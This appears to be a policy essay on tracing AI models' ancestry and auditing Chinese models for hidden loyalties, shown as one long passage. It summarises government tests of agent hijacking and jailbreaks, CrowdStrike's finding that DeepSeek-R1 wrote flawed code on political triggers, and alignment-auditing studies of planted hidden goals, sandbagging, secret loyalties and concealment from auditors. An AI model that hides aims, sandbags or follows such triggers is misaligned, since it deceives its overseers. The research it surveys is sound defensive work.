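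Even specialists make mistakes about which models were built from which. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, states that R1 was built on Qwen and Llama, but this is true only of R1's small versions. Luong also counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026, so a government list of Chinese models and everything derived from them would be out of date the day it was published.

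### How to trace a model's ancestry

The easiest evidence to find is what developers publish. Someone who downloads a model can inspect its configuration files and its tokeniser, the component that splits text into pieces, both of which often carry over from the base model. Licences can also help. Moonshot's requires the largest commercial products built on Kimi K2.5 to display the model's name, though Moonshot said Cursor had used the model under an authorised arrangement with an American hosting company.

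Asking a model who made it is much less reliable, because its answer comes from its training and instructions. American agencies reported in September 2026 that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had planted instructions to try to make Anthropic's Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product.

Researchers can compare two models directly if the parameters of both are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical test for whether two models began from separate random starting points. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, which can be reordered along with their connections without changing what the model does. The order of the units is unrelated in two models trained separately, but it still lines up between a model and its descendant.

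The test first measures how similar the two models are. It then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If *N* is the number of shuffled copies, and *k* is the number of copies at least as similar as the original, then:

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *N*)

If none of 99 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, *p* is 0.01. An auditor who treats models as related whenever *p* is 0.01 or less will wrongly link at most 1% of unrelated pairs, provided the test's assumptions hold. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. A developer could defeat the simplest test by reordering the units before release, so Zhu and colleagues also designed one that matches units by how they respond to text. This test still worked against such disguises and could find individual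 layers that one model had inherited from another, but its error rate doesn't have the same mathematical guarantee.

Cursor has not released Composer 2's parameters, so outsiders cannot run either test on it and would have to judge it by its outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, and checked whether their answers agreed more often than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the method found 80% to 90% of the descendants, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were descendants. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, while Kimi has about a trillion, so these error rates may not apply to it.

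The second of those figures is a predictive value, so it depends on the base rate. If a contractor tested 1,000 models for descent from Qwen and 300 were descendants, a tool might correctly flag 255 and wrongly flag 22, which gives a predictive value of 92%. If only 10 were descendants, the same tool would correctly flag 8 or 9 and wrongly flag about 31, and its predictive value would fall to about 21%.

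Still, these tests have major advantages over a loyalty board. Descent from Qwen is far more common than espionage, and researchers can measure a test's mistakes by checking its results against developers' own records. The government could also make access to the parameters a condition of sale and use the stronger test. But even after establishing with some confidence that a product descended from a Chinese model, it would still have to find out whether the Chinese developer had put anything harmful in that model.

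### Why the origin of training data settles so little

Whether a model inherited its parameters from Kimi is a yes-or-no question, but the national origin of its training data is harder to establish. Luong reports that one Qwen model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and that most models people call open are released without their training data. Even an auditor who had the data would have to decide what makes a document Chinese, and whether that includes a paper a Chinese physicist wrote in English for an American journal or a Mandarin web page generated by a chatbot in California.

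In a September 2026 advisory about data going from the United States to China, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six companies of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies collected billions of tokens from American models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, often through resellers that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of the companies' development.

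Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of those models existed, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until September 2025. DeepSeek did release later updates under the same names, which may be what the agencies meant. The inconsistencies do not disprove the general accusation, but they show how hard it is to record what went into a particular model, even for agencies with access to intelligence and to companies' records.

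Comparing parameters would not reveal distillation, because the student model can start from its own random parameters and still learn from the teacher's answers. Similar outputs suggest distillation but don't prove it, because text from American chatbots is all over the web, and a Chinese model could pick up their phrasing there even if its developer never queried them.

If training data determined loyalty, the advisory would imply that DeepSeek's models are partly American and therefore more acceptable to the Pentagon, but the agencies don't conclude this. They object that Chinese companies took valuable capabilities and broke the terms of service, and neither is a reason to expect the resulting model to serve Washington or Beijing.

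A model trained on another model's answers may pick up its hidden traits, depending on which models are involved. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned birds. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. Kimi could therefore have picked up GPT-4o's visible habits, but probably not a concealed loyalty by this route. The risk is greater when a company distils one Qwen model into another, because the two may share a base.

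Influence can also enter a model whose developer has done nothing wrong, through the Chinese state media text that Waight and colleagues found in ordinary web data or through a few hundred poisoned documents. A rule against Chinese training data would be nearly impossible to follow and would not stop a Chinese agency from publishing its text on an American website.

The House chairmen whose November 2026 report criticised Cursor's owner also proposed an "AI bill of materials", according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). Such a document could list a product's components as a food label lists ingredients. With one, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the first day. It could also name the large datasets behind a model, but it could not show whether the millions of unknown people who wrote the text in them were trustworthy.

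The security agencies' advice may make the data even harder to judge. They recommend that American companies subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect someone of distillation, to make the answers less useful as training data. If a Chinese developer trains a model on the altered answers and releases it for anyone to download, any American company that builds on it will inherit whatever damage those answers did.

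## What government tests of Chinese models found

Tracing a product back to DeepSeek or Kimi helps a buyer only if Chinese models behave differently from others. CAISI has published tests of Chinese models since September 2025, which offer a partial check. The results support using origin as a guide to political bias, at least when people write to a model in Chinese. Origin is a weaker guide to security, because results have varied widely between Chinese companies' models. The tests measured capability, open bias and weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. CAISI did not design them to find a hidden loyalty, which takes a different kind of audit.

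### DeepSeek in 2025

CAISI's first report covered three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and with Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

In a hijacking test, testers hide malicious instructions in the material an AI agent is working on. CAISI had worked on this method in early 2025 with an American model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated settings that included an office and a bank. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reported that agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow the malicious instructions. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. In simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on the user's login details.

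CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

Neither figure is evidence that DeepSeek's models serve China, since anyone could exploit these weaknesses. A state that gave a model a hidden loyalty would probably not want strangers to be able to hijack it so easily. The hijacking result is still a good reason to keep these models away from sensitive email, since Chinese intelligence could exploit the weakness too, but that reason would apply equally to an American model with the same score.

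Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes one reaction that "PRC models are easier to subvert". CAISI had tested three models, all from one company, DeepSeek, and the newest, V3.1, was less secure than R1-0528.

### Political bias depends on the language

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one set of questions, 5% of V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers matched misleading party talking points, compared with 2% to 3% of the American models' answers.

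CAISI found a wider gap between languages when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It measured the average share of party talking points the model agreed with in its answers. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. These scores can't be compared directly with September's, because CAISI had since added questions.

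Kimi's score in Chinese was almost four times its score in English, although its developer, owner and parameters were the same in every language. Pan and Xu found a similar pattern when they counted refusals. This pattern fits censorship for a domestic audience better than an attempt to influence foreigners, since a government using Kimi to win over Arabic or Spanish speakers would want the bias to appear in those languages.

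The bias can still affect users outside China. An American analyst or a reader in Taiwan who asks Kimi in Chinese about Chinese politics may get an answer that leans towards the Chinese Communist Party. A programmer who asks it in English to fix a spreadsheet is much less likely to encounter the problem.

### GLM-5.2 and the models after it

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly named Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers collected 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents. Each attack was designed to make the agent carry out one of four malicious tasks. The testers chose the most effective attack against each model in practice runs and used it in the real test, as a competent attacker would. None of the public attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2.

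A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that searched for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these adaptive attacks than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because CAISI used only one malicious task and one hiding place, and ran the test five times.

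Even a perfect score on both tests would not rule out a backdoor. A backdoor works rather like a hijacking attack with a secret password, and if Z.ai had planted one, the password would be unlikely to appear among 31 attacks copied from the internet. An automated search could find the password by luck, but only if it resembled something the search was likely to try.

GLM-5.2 also resisted jailbreaks better than DeepSeek's 2025 models. CAISI gave it 30 cyber requests that clearly stated a harmful or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked for working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without giving a malicious reason. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models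 did.

The other reports from 2026 cover security in less depth. CAISI (2026) tested only the capability and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the earlier tests, from September 2025, an American model had done similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model, but V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) joined CAISI to test Kimi K3, a newer Moonshot model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of attacks on software and on a simulated company network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting a 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

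The table shows what the five reports published between September 2025 and July 2026 found about security and bias.

| Model and report date | Agent hijacking | Safeguards against misuse | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Most secure model hijacked 12 times as often as US frontier models | Most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak | Four times as many as US models |
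| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | No result | No result | About 26% agreement in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | No result | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | No public attack succeeded; weaker than closed US models under adaptive attack | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but not exploit building | No result |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | No result | Attempted cyberattacks when asked | No result |

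An August article from the think tank CNAS (2026) counts five CAISI reports on Chinese models and overstates their results when it says they found significant security vulnerabilities and "deep ideological alignment" with the party. Only two of the five reports give results on party narratives, and only two give results on hijacking, one of which is largely favourable to the Chinese model.

The article, which Just Security also published, proposes holding American and Chinese models to the same testing standards and predicts that "no Chinese model would come close" to passing. GLM-5.2 did as well as any model could on public hijacking attacks. It might well fail on misuse, depending on where the standard set the threshold.

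Political bias in Chinese is the most consistent of these traits. It appeared in the DeepSeek models and in Kimi K2 Thinking, and Pan and Xu found it to varying degrees in all four Chinese models they studied. Readiness to help with cyberattacks may also be common, since both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 attempted exploits. How easily an attacker can hijack a model depends much more on the developer, even among companies in the same country and subject to the same laws. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated, which included a DeepSeek V4 model and Kimi K2.6.

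A good result also may not carry over to the next version. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by September 2026, and CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and their test differed from CAISI's. The two results therefore do not prove that Z.ai weakened its safeguards, but a buyer could not safely rely on GLM-5.2's score when choosing GLM-5.3.

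### How fair the comparison is

All the Chinese models in these reports are open-weight, while most of the American ones are closed. In the security tests for GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the publicly available versions of Opus and GPT-5.5 with any additional safeguards their developers had set up, such as separate programs that screen requests about dangerous subjects. It ran the Chinese models without additional safeguards, because a company running a downloaded model on its own machines would not have them.

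That comparison is sensible for a company choosing between two products, but it cannot separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of being open-weight. An American open-weight model run on the same company's machines would lack those additional safeguards too. Anyone with the parameters can also retrain a model to stop refusing requests, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says would cost a few thousand dollars for GLM-5.3.

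Comparing DeepSeek's models with OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is American and open-weight, could help separate the effect of openness from that of country of origin. If gpt-oss were as easy to hijack as a DeepSeek model of similar age and ability, openness would probably explain much of the gap. If it were much harder to hijack, the developer's training would be the likelier cause. CAISI included gpt-oss in its 2025 evaluation, but the headline figures are averages for the American models, so they do not show its score.

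CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers, not through the services that DeepSeek and Z.ai sell. It warned that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security. The evaluations therefore don't show what either company does with its customers' data, which is the concern where origin matters most.

The models' ages explain some of the gap in 2025, but probably not all of it. R1 came out in January 2025, seven months before GPT-5. But R1-0528 came out within a week of Opus 4, and V3.1 came out shortly after GPT-5 but was less secure than R1-0528. Age is a bigger problem when comparing GLM-5.2 with the earlier DeepSeek models, because developers everywhere had another year to work on preventing hijacking. Comparing GLM-5.2 with other Chinese models of 2026 largely avoids this problem.

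President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI's tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI. Its listed duties also include representing American interests abroad and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. CAISI has published a score for how often models repeat the Chinese government's misleading claims, but these reports have no equivalent score for the American government's. The reports can therefore show that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's claims more than American models do, but not that Chinese models are more biased towards governments in general. The China Initiative had the same limitation because it focused on one country.

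There are still some reasons to trust the measurements. CAISI published results that favoured Chinese developers, including GLM-5.2's resistance to public attacks and V4 Pro's low cost. It committed to its benchmarks for V4 Pro in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly. In its own tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, and CAISI had also found the two models comparable. This agreement supports CAISI's capability figures, but there is no similar outside check here on its political scores.

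### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

The House committees found in their November 2026 report that Chinese models may differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect". CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, had already described a possible example in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write software and changed only the description of who would use it.

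They wrote 50 coding tasks, on subjects such as databases and cryptography, and paired each with 121 descriptions, one of them blank. For example, they might tell R1 that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, or for an organisation run by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. They sent each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times. Another AI model then rated the security of the code on a scale from 1 to 5. A person rated 85 of the answers as a check, and the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

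R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt included no description. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about 8 more flawed programs in every 100. The location was irrelevant to the task.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers with each description (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 per 250 answers with no description. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, in about 3% of comparisons. CrowdStrike tried 120 descriptions, so it could expect three or four such gaps even if none of the descriptions affected R1's code.

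CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Beijing censors these subjects, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But CrowdStrike does not publish the rates for most descriptions, or say whether the Western models' code also got worse when the same subjects came up. Without those figures, it is hard to know how large the effect is or whether it is specific to R1.

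R1's refusals are clearer. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while the Western models almost always wrote it. In its reasoning, which users of an open model can read, R1 sometimes called Falun Gong "a sensitive group", planned the program in detail, and then refused in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model with no outside filter, so the refusals must come from R1's training.

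In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur organisation. It produced one with a sign-up form, a database of members and a page for administrators, but no working login check, so anyone could have opened the administrators' page and read the members' details. When the researchers repeated the request, every site had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A similar request for a football fan club's website also produced some flaws, but they were much milder.

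This looks much like the backdoor in Banerjee and Aarne's example, where a coding model writes worse code for the people its principal wants to harm. The Chinese government would have an obvious use for the membership list of a Uyghur organisation abroad.

CrowdStrike nevertheless thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that R1 learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. When a prompt contained one of those words, the association might have worsened R1's behaviour in general, including its programming. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way on a narrow subject makes it behave badly on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine the cause.

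The details mostly favour a side effect:

- A saboteur would want code that works and hides a flaw only the saboteur knows how to use. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's program was not even valid code, and any visitor could have found the open administrators' page.
- A model meant to spy on Falun Gong should accept the group's requests. Refusing nearly half of them drives away the intended victims.
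- R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no sensitive words at all, and an extra 8 percentage points would be an unreliable way to get into a particular system.

This evidence doesn't rule out that the flaws were planted deliberately. Crude flaws are easy to pass off as ordinary mistakes, and a state might accept an unreliable method if it took almost no effort to use against thousands of organisations. But the political training that CrowdStrike describes would explain both the refusals and the bad code, while a plan to plant flaws would explain only the code.

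CrowdStrike found the same behaviour, often in a more extreme form, in R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned from R1's answers. The effect can therefore pass to a model with an American base through ordinary training text, and a buyer who checked only the base model would have missed the problem. The transfer does not help identify the cause, because either a side effect or a planted flaw could spread this way.

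Researchers could test the side-effect explanation by taking a model that writes equally good code for everyone, training it only to avoid the subjects that China censors, and checking whether its code for Tibetan users gets worse. If it did, the political training alone would be enough to explain what happened in R1. They could also run CrowdStrike's prompts on R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version of R1. If its code were still worse for Uyghurs, deliberate design would look somewhat more plausible.

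The cause of the flaws makes little difference to a Uyghur group choosing a coding tool, because the website would expose its members either way. But a government deciding whether DeepSeek's models serve Beijing needs to know the cause. If the flaws are a side effect, R1 has a dangerous bias but no hidden loyalty, because nobody trained it to advance an interest by writing bad code.

R1's origin helped CrowdStrike find the problem. The researchers knew which subjects the Chinese government censors, so they knew which words to try, and they acknowledge that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. Testers who know a developer's country can make similar guesses about other models, but they would have much more trouble finding a trigger unrelated to politics, such as a date or the name of a software project.

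## Whether tests can find a loyalty that is hidden

CrowdStrike had Beijing's censorship as a clue, but an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty may have nothing as helpful, and may not know what triggers the loyalty or whose interests the model serves. To measure how well audits work under these conditions, researchers plant a hidden aim in a model and ask people or AI agents who don't know the aim to find it.

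### How an audit works

Questioning is the simplest method. The auditor asks the model about its aims and, if it denies having a hidden one, tries to get around the denial. For example, the auditor can write the first few words of the model's answer and let it continue, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. A model trained to keep a secret as an assistant sometimes reveals it when writing as somebody else.

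Automated scenario testing is a way to test how a model behaves. With Petri, a widely used tool from Anthropic, one AI model invents a situation for the model under test, plays everyone else in it and tries to provoke a particular behaviour. Another AI model then scores the transcript. To check for loyalty to a state, an auditor might have the model under test advise a fictional energy ministry on a pipeline and see whose interests the advice favours.

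Auditors who have a model's parameters can also read its internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers train separate tools to sort these numbers into recognisable concepts, such as flattery or government regulation. An auditor can see which concepts are active during an innocent conversation, or strengthen one and watch how the model's answers change.

The last method is to search the training data for examples that could have taught the model a hidden aim. Banerjee and Aarne recommend filtering for poisoned text and recording where all the data came from. Filters can miss text that looks harmless, like the lists of numbers that passed on a liking for owls.

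How much outsiders can check depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can read the internal activity of an open-weight Chinese model, but they need the developer's permission to do so for a closed American one. An independent auditor can therefore examine DeepSeek's models more thoroughly than OpenAI's best ones. Few companies in either country publish their training data.

### What auditors have found

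In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One symptom was that it put chocolate in unsuitable recipes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model.

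Access probably explains much of the difference, but the experiment had only four teams and one model, so luck and skill could matter too. Later papers disagree about how well direct questioning worked in this experiment. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) puts its success rate at zero, while *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes mixed success.

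Anthropic later had an AI agent try to find a model's hidden goal, a challenge it had given to human teams. The agent could chat with the model, analyse data and read the model's internal activity. It found the goal 42% of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

AuditBench allows a broader comparison because it contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 planted behaviours and not to confess it. The behaviour closest to a hidden loyalty is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each attempt with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right.

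The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. This rose to 58% with the best tool, which had another AI model write up to 100 varied texts for the model under test to continue. Tools that read internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51% across tools for the easiest group and 22% for the hardest.

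Real audits could succeed more or less often than these rates suggest. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might do better. But a real adversary could take more care than the researchers did, and a real auditor could not accuse a model of ten different things and count it as a success if one was true. AuditBench also has no clean models, so it cannot measure how often the investigator would wrongly accuse one.

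In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe their own hidden behaviour. They trained a small add-on, called an adapter, using hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to models it had not been trained on. An investigator using the adapter succeeded on AuditBench 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best method in their comparison. In AuditBench's corrected results, the best of its own tools had a 58% success rate, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

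On a copy of Marks's model, the adapter revealed 16 of 52 known habits but never the aim that connected them. An audit for loyalty could fail in the same way, showing that a model takes Russia's side on gas pipelines and Arctic shipping but not whether anybody had trained it to serve Russia.

The adapter was also much better at revealing behaviour that researchers had added to a base model than behaviour already in it. In tests of two behaviours, the share of answers that described the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% for one and from 26% to 10% for the other when the behaviour was in the base model from the start. If the same holds for larger models, an adapter built for Kimi K2.5 would be more likely to reveal something Cursor had added to Composer 2 than something Moonshot had put in Kimi.

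Lamerton and Roger studied hidden loyalty directly, using models that secretly favoured a particular politician. Auditors who questioned the models found nothing until they knew which politician the model favoured, and even then they found little.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* is more optimistic, arguing that auditors without access to a model's internals could probably catch a secret loyalty today, though this may change as models get better at hiding secrets. The two views may be compatible, because Lamerton and Roger's models showed their loyalty only in narrow circumstances, and a loyalty that affected more of a model's answers would give auditors more to find.

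### Clean models that look disloyal

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests to hide what it can do. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify those two. The institute included the other three to check for false alarms.

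| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Working time, all auditors combined | 160 hours | 80 hours |
| What the auditors could do | Read transcripts, question the models, read internal activity | Also train the models |
| Models classified correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three clean ones. The opposing team had given the models distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, so this rate of false alarms is not typical. But ordinary models have odd habits too. The auditors treated harmless oddities as signs of deception, much as the wartime boards treated judo as a sign of loyalty to Japan.

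In Lamerton and Roger's tests, some models with no planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers when auditors knew all the details of the loyalty planted in other models and prompted strongly for it. The smallest clean model did so in 14 of 20 conversations, compared with 8 of 20 for the loyal model of the same size. The samples are too small to show that the clean model gives such answers more often, but a loyal-looking answer under strong prompting provides very little evidence of a planted loyalty.

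A model's confession can be unreliable too. Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, and the models often reported faults they did not have. The investigator wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Shenoy and colleagues measured a similar problem with their adapter. It produced claims of sandbagging in 33% of answers from the two models that Taylor's team had trained to sandbag, but also in 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that were not sandbagging. If 1 model in 100 were sandbagging, one such answer would raise the chance that a particular model was sandbagging from 1% to only about 2%.

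False alarms do less harm when auditors search training data. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model read random samples of 100 training conversations and rate how concerning each one was. When planted conversations made up an eighth of the data, 5 of the 7 conversations with the worst rating were planted, but when they made up about 3%, only 1 of the 3 with the worst rating was. The predictive value fell with the base rate, as it does for the polygraph, but a person can check three suspicious conversations in a few minutes by reading them.

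### What origin can tell an auditor

If auditors find almost nothing until they know whom a model serves, a model's origin is most useful for suggesting whom to test for. Lamerton and Roger propose testing each plausible principal in each situation that might activate the loyalty, with perhaps 20 conversations for each combination. With the 25 priority principals from the essay on secretly loyal AIs and, say, 10 kinds of situation, that is 5,000 conversations per model. Testing for 2,000 principals would take 400,000. Few auditors could run that many, so they need a reason to test for some principals first.

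When testers list the parties a model might secretly be loyal to, its country of origin affects the order of the list more than its length. For a DeepSeek model, senior Chinese officials would be near the top. For an American model, the list might start with the developer's executives and American officials, but it should also include foreign states with a reason to tamper with a model that American agencies use.

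Auditors should judge a model's loyalty to one principal by comparing how it treats others. In one check, Lamerton and Roger replaced the favoured politician with four others, and the real loyalty stood out on three of four scores. It did not stand out in another check, where the auditors knew the politician but not what activated the loyalty. An auditor who suspects a model of serving Beijing could similarly give it a fictional trade dispute involving China, then replace China with India or Brazil. If the model helps all three equally, the test has found no special loyalty to Beijing, even if some answers looked bad on their own.

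Origin can also suggest what behaviour to look for. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small part of a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should pick it up more easily than one that has to learn it from nothing. They measured this with a ratio:

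*R* = (strength of the behaviour after training a small part) / (strength after training all the adjustable parameters)

The method was tried on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. After training with 5% of the adjustable parameters, *R* was 0.64 for that habit and 0 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished five models with planted behaviours from clean controls, which ten questioning techniques could not do.

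The auditor has to guess roughly what the behaviour is, but does not have to know what triggers it. With a Chinese model, for example, the auditor might guess that it sabotages code for Taiwanese users and train it on examples of such code. The auditor should then train American models on the same examples as controls. Kane and colleagues have not tried the method on a planted loyalty or compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

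Another technique can search for differences between two models without first guessing what to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of two models to find concepts that appeared in only one of them. They found a concept for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama 3.1. Strengthening the first made Qwen's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and strengthening the second made Llama assert American superiority.

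Each model had a bias that matched its country of origin, and the method found the American bias as readily as the Chinese one. CAISI's published scores, by contrast, covered only Chinese narratives. Neither bias is evidence of a hidden loyalty, since ordinary training text or open censorship rules could have produced it. The technique also gave more false alarms than older versions in a simulation with known answers, so an auditor would have to check each difference it found.

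Telling an auditor what to look for is risky, even when the auditor is a machine. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor records of how a model had behaved on earlier tests. Scores for cheating on impossible coding tasks rose for all four pairs of auditor and model, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1 on a 10-point scale. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor received only a short description of the earlier test. The records had no consistent effect on the other two behaviours studied.

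Slater and colleagues did not test the effect of naming a developer's country. But an auditor told to look for Chinese influence might build more leading scenarios and get more alarming answers from any model. Agencies could reduce this risk by using the same instructions and scenarios for American and Chinese models, and by hiding the developer's name from whoever scores the results.

### Testing 200 models

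An invented example shows how much origin can help and what its drawbacks are. A government is considering 200 models, of which 2 are loyal to a hidden principal and 198 are clean. Those 2 and 60 of the clean models come from a country the government distrusts. Its test flags half of the models with a hidden loyalty and 5% of the clean ones. The figures below are averages, so some are fractions.

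| Both loyal models are foreign | Models flagged | Loyal models among them | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | 62 | 2 | 3% |
| Test on all 200 | 10.9 | 1 | 9% |
| Test on the 62 marked models only | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Using the marker to choose which models to test works much better here than either method alone. It finds as many loyal models as testing every model, with 3 false alarms instead of 9.9 and 138 fewer tests for the government to run. Three out of four flags are still wrong, so a flag should lead to a closer investigation, not directly to a ban.

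Passing the test doesn't prove much either. The test misses half of the models that are loyal to the hidden principal, so when a marked model passes, its chance of being loyal to that principal falls only from 3.2% to 1.7%.

The marker works so well in this example because both loyal models have it, but a real government could not know that. Suppose one of the two is domestic, perhaps because a foreign service poisoned its training data, as in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario. The other loyal model and the 60 clean ones still have the marker.

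| One loyal model is domestic | Models flagged | Loyal models among them | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker alone | 61 | 1 | 2% |
| Test on all 200 | 10.9 | 1 | 9% |
| Test on the 61 marked models only | 3.5 | 0.5 | 14% |

Testing only marked models still gives the highest share of correct flags, but it now finds half as many loyal models as testing everything. It cannot find the domestic one, however good the test is. That model may be the more dangerous of the two, because agencies are more likely to trust it with sensitive work.

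Testing the other 139 models would add, on average, 0.5 correct flags and 6.9 false alarms. A flag on an unmarked model would be right about 7% of the time, compared with 14% for a marked one. That difference could justify testing foreign models first or more thoroughly, but it hardly justifies leaving domestic models untested.

The government could also run a second test on every model that the first one flags. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, half of the models that failed both would be loyal, but each loyal model would have only a one in four chance of failing both. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, since a loyal model that behaves oddly in conversation may fail several tests.

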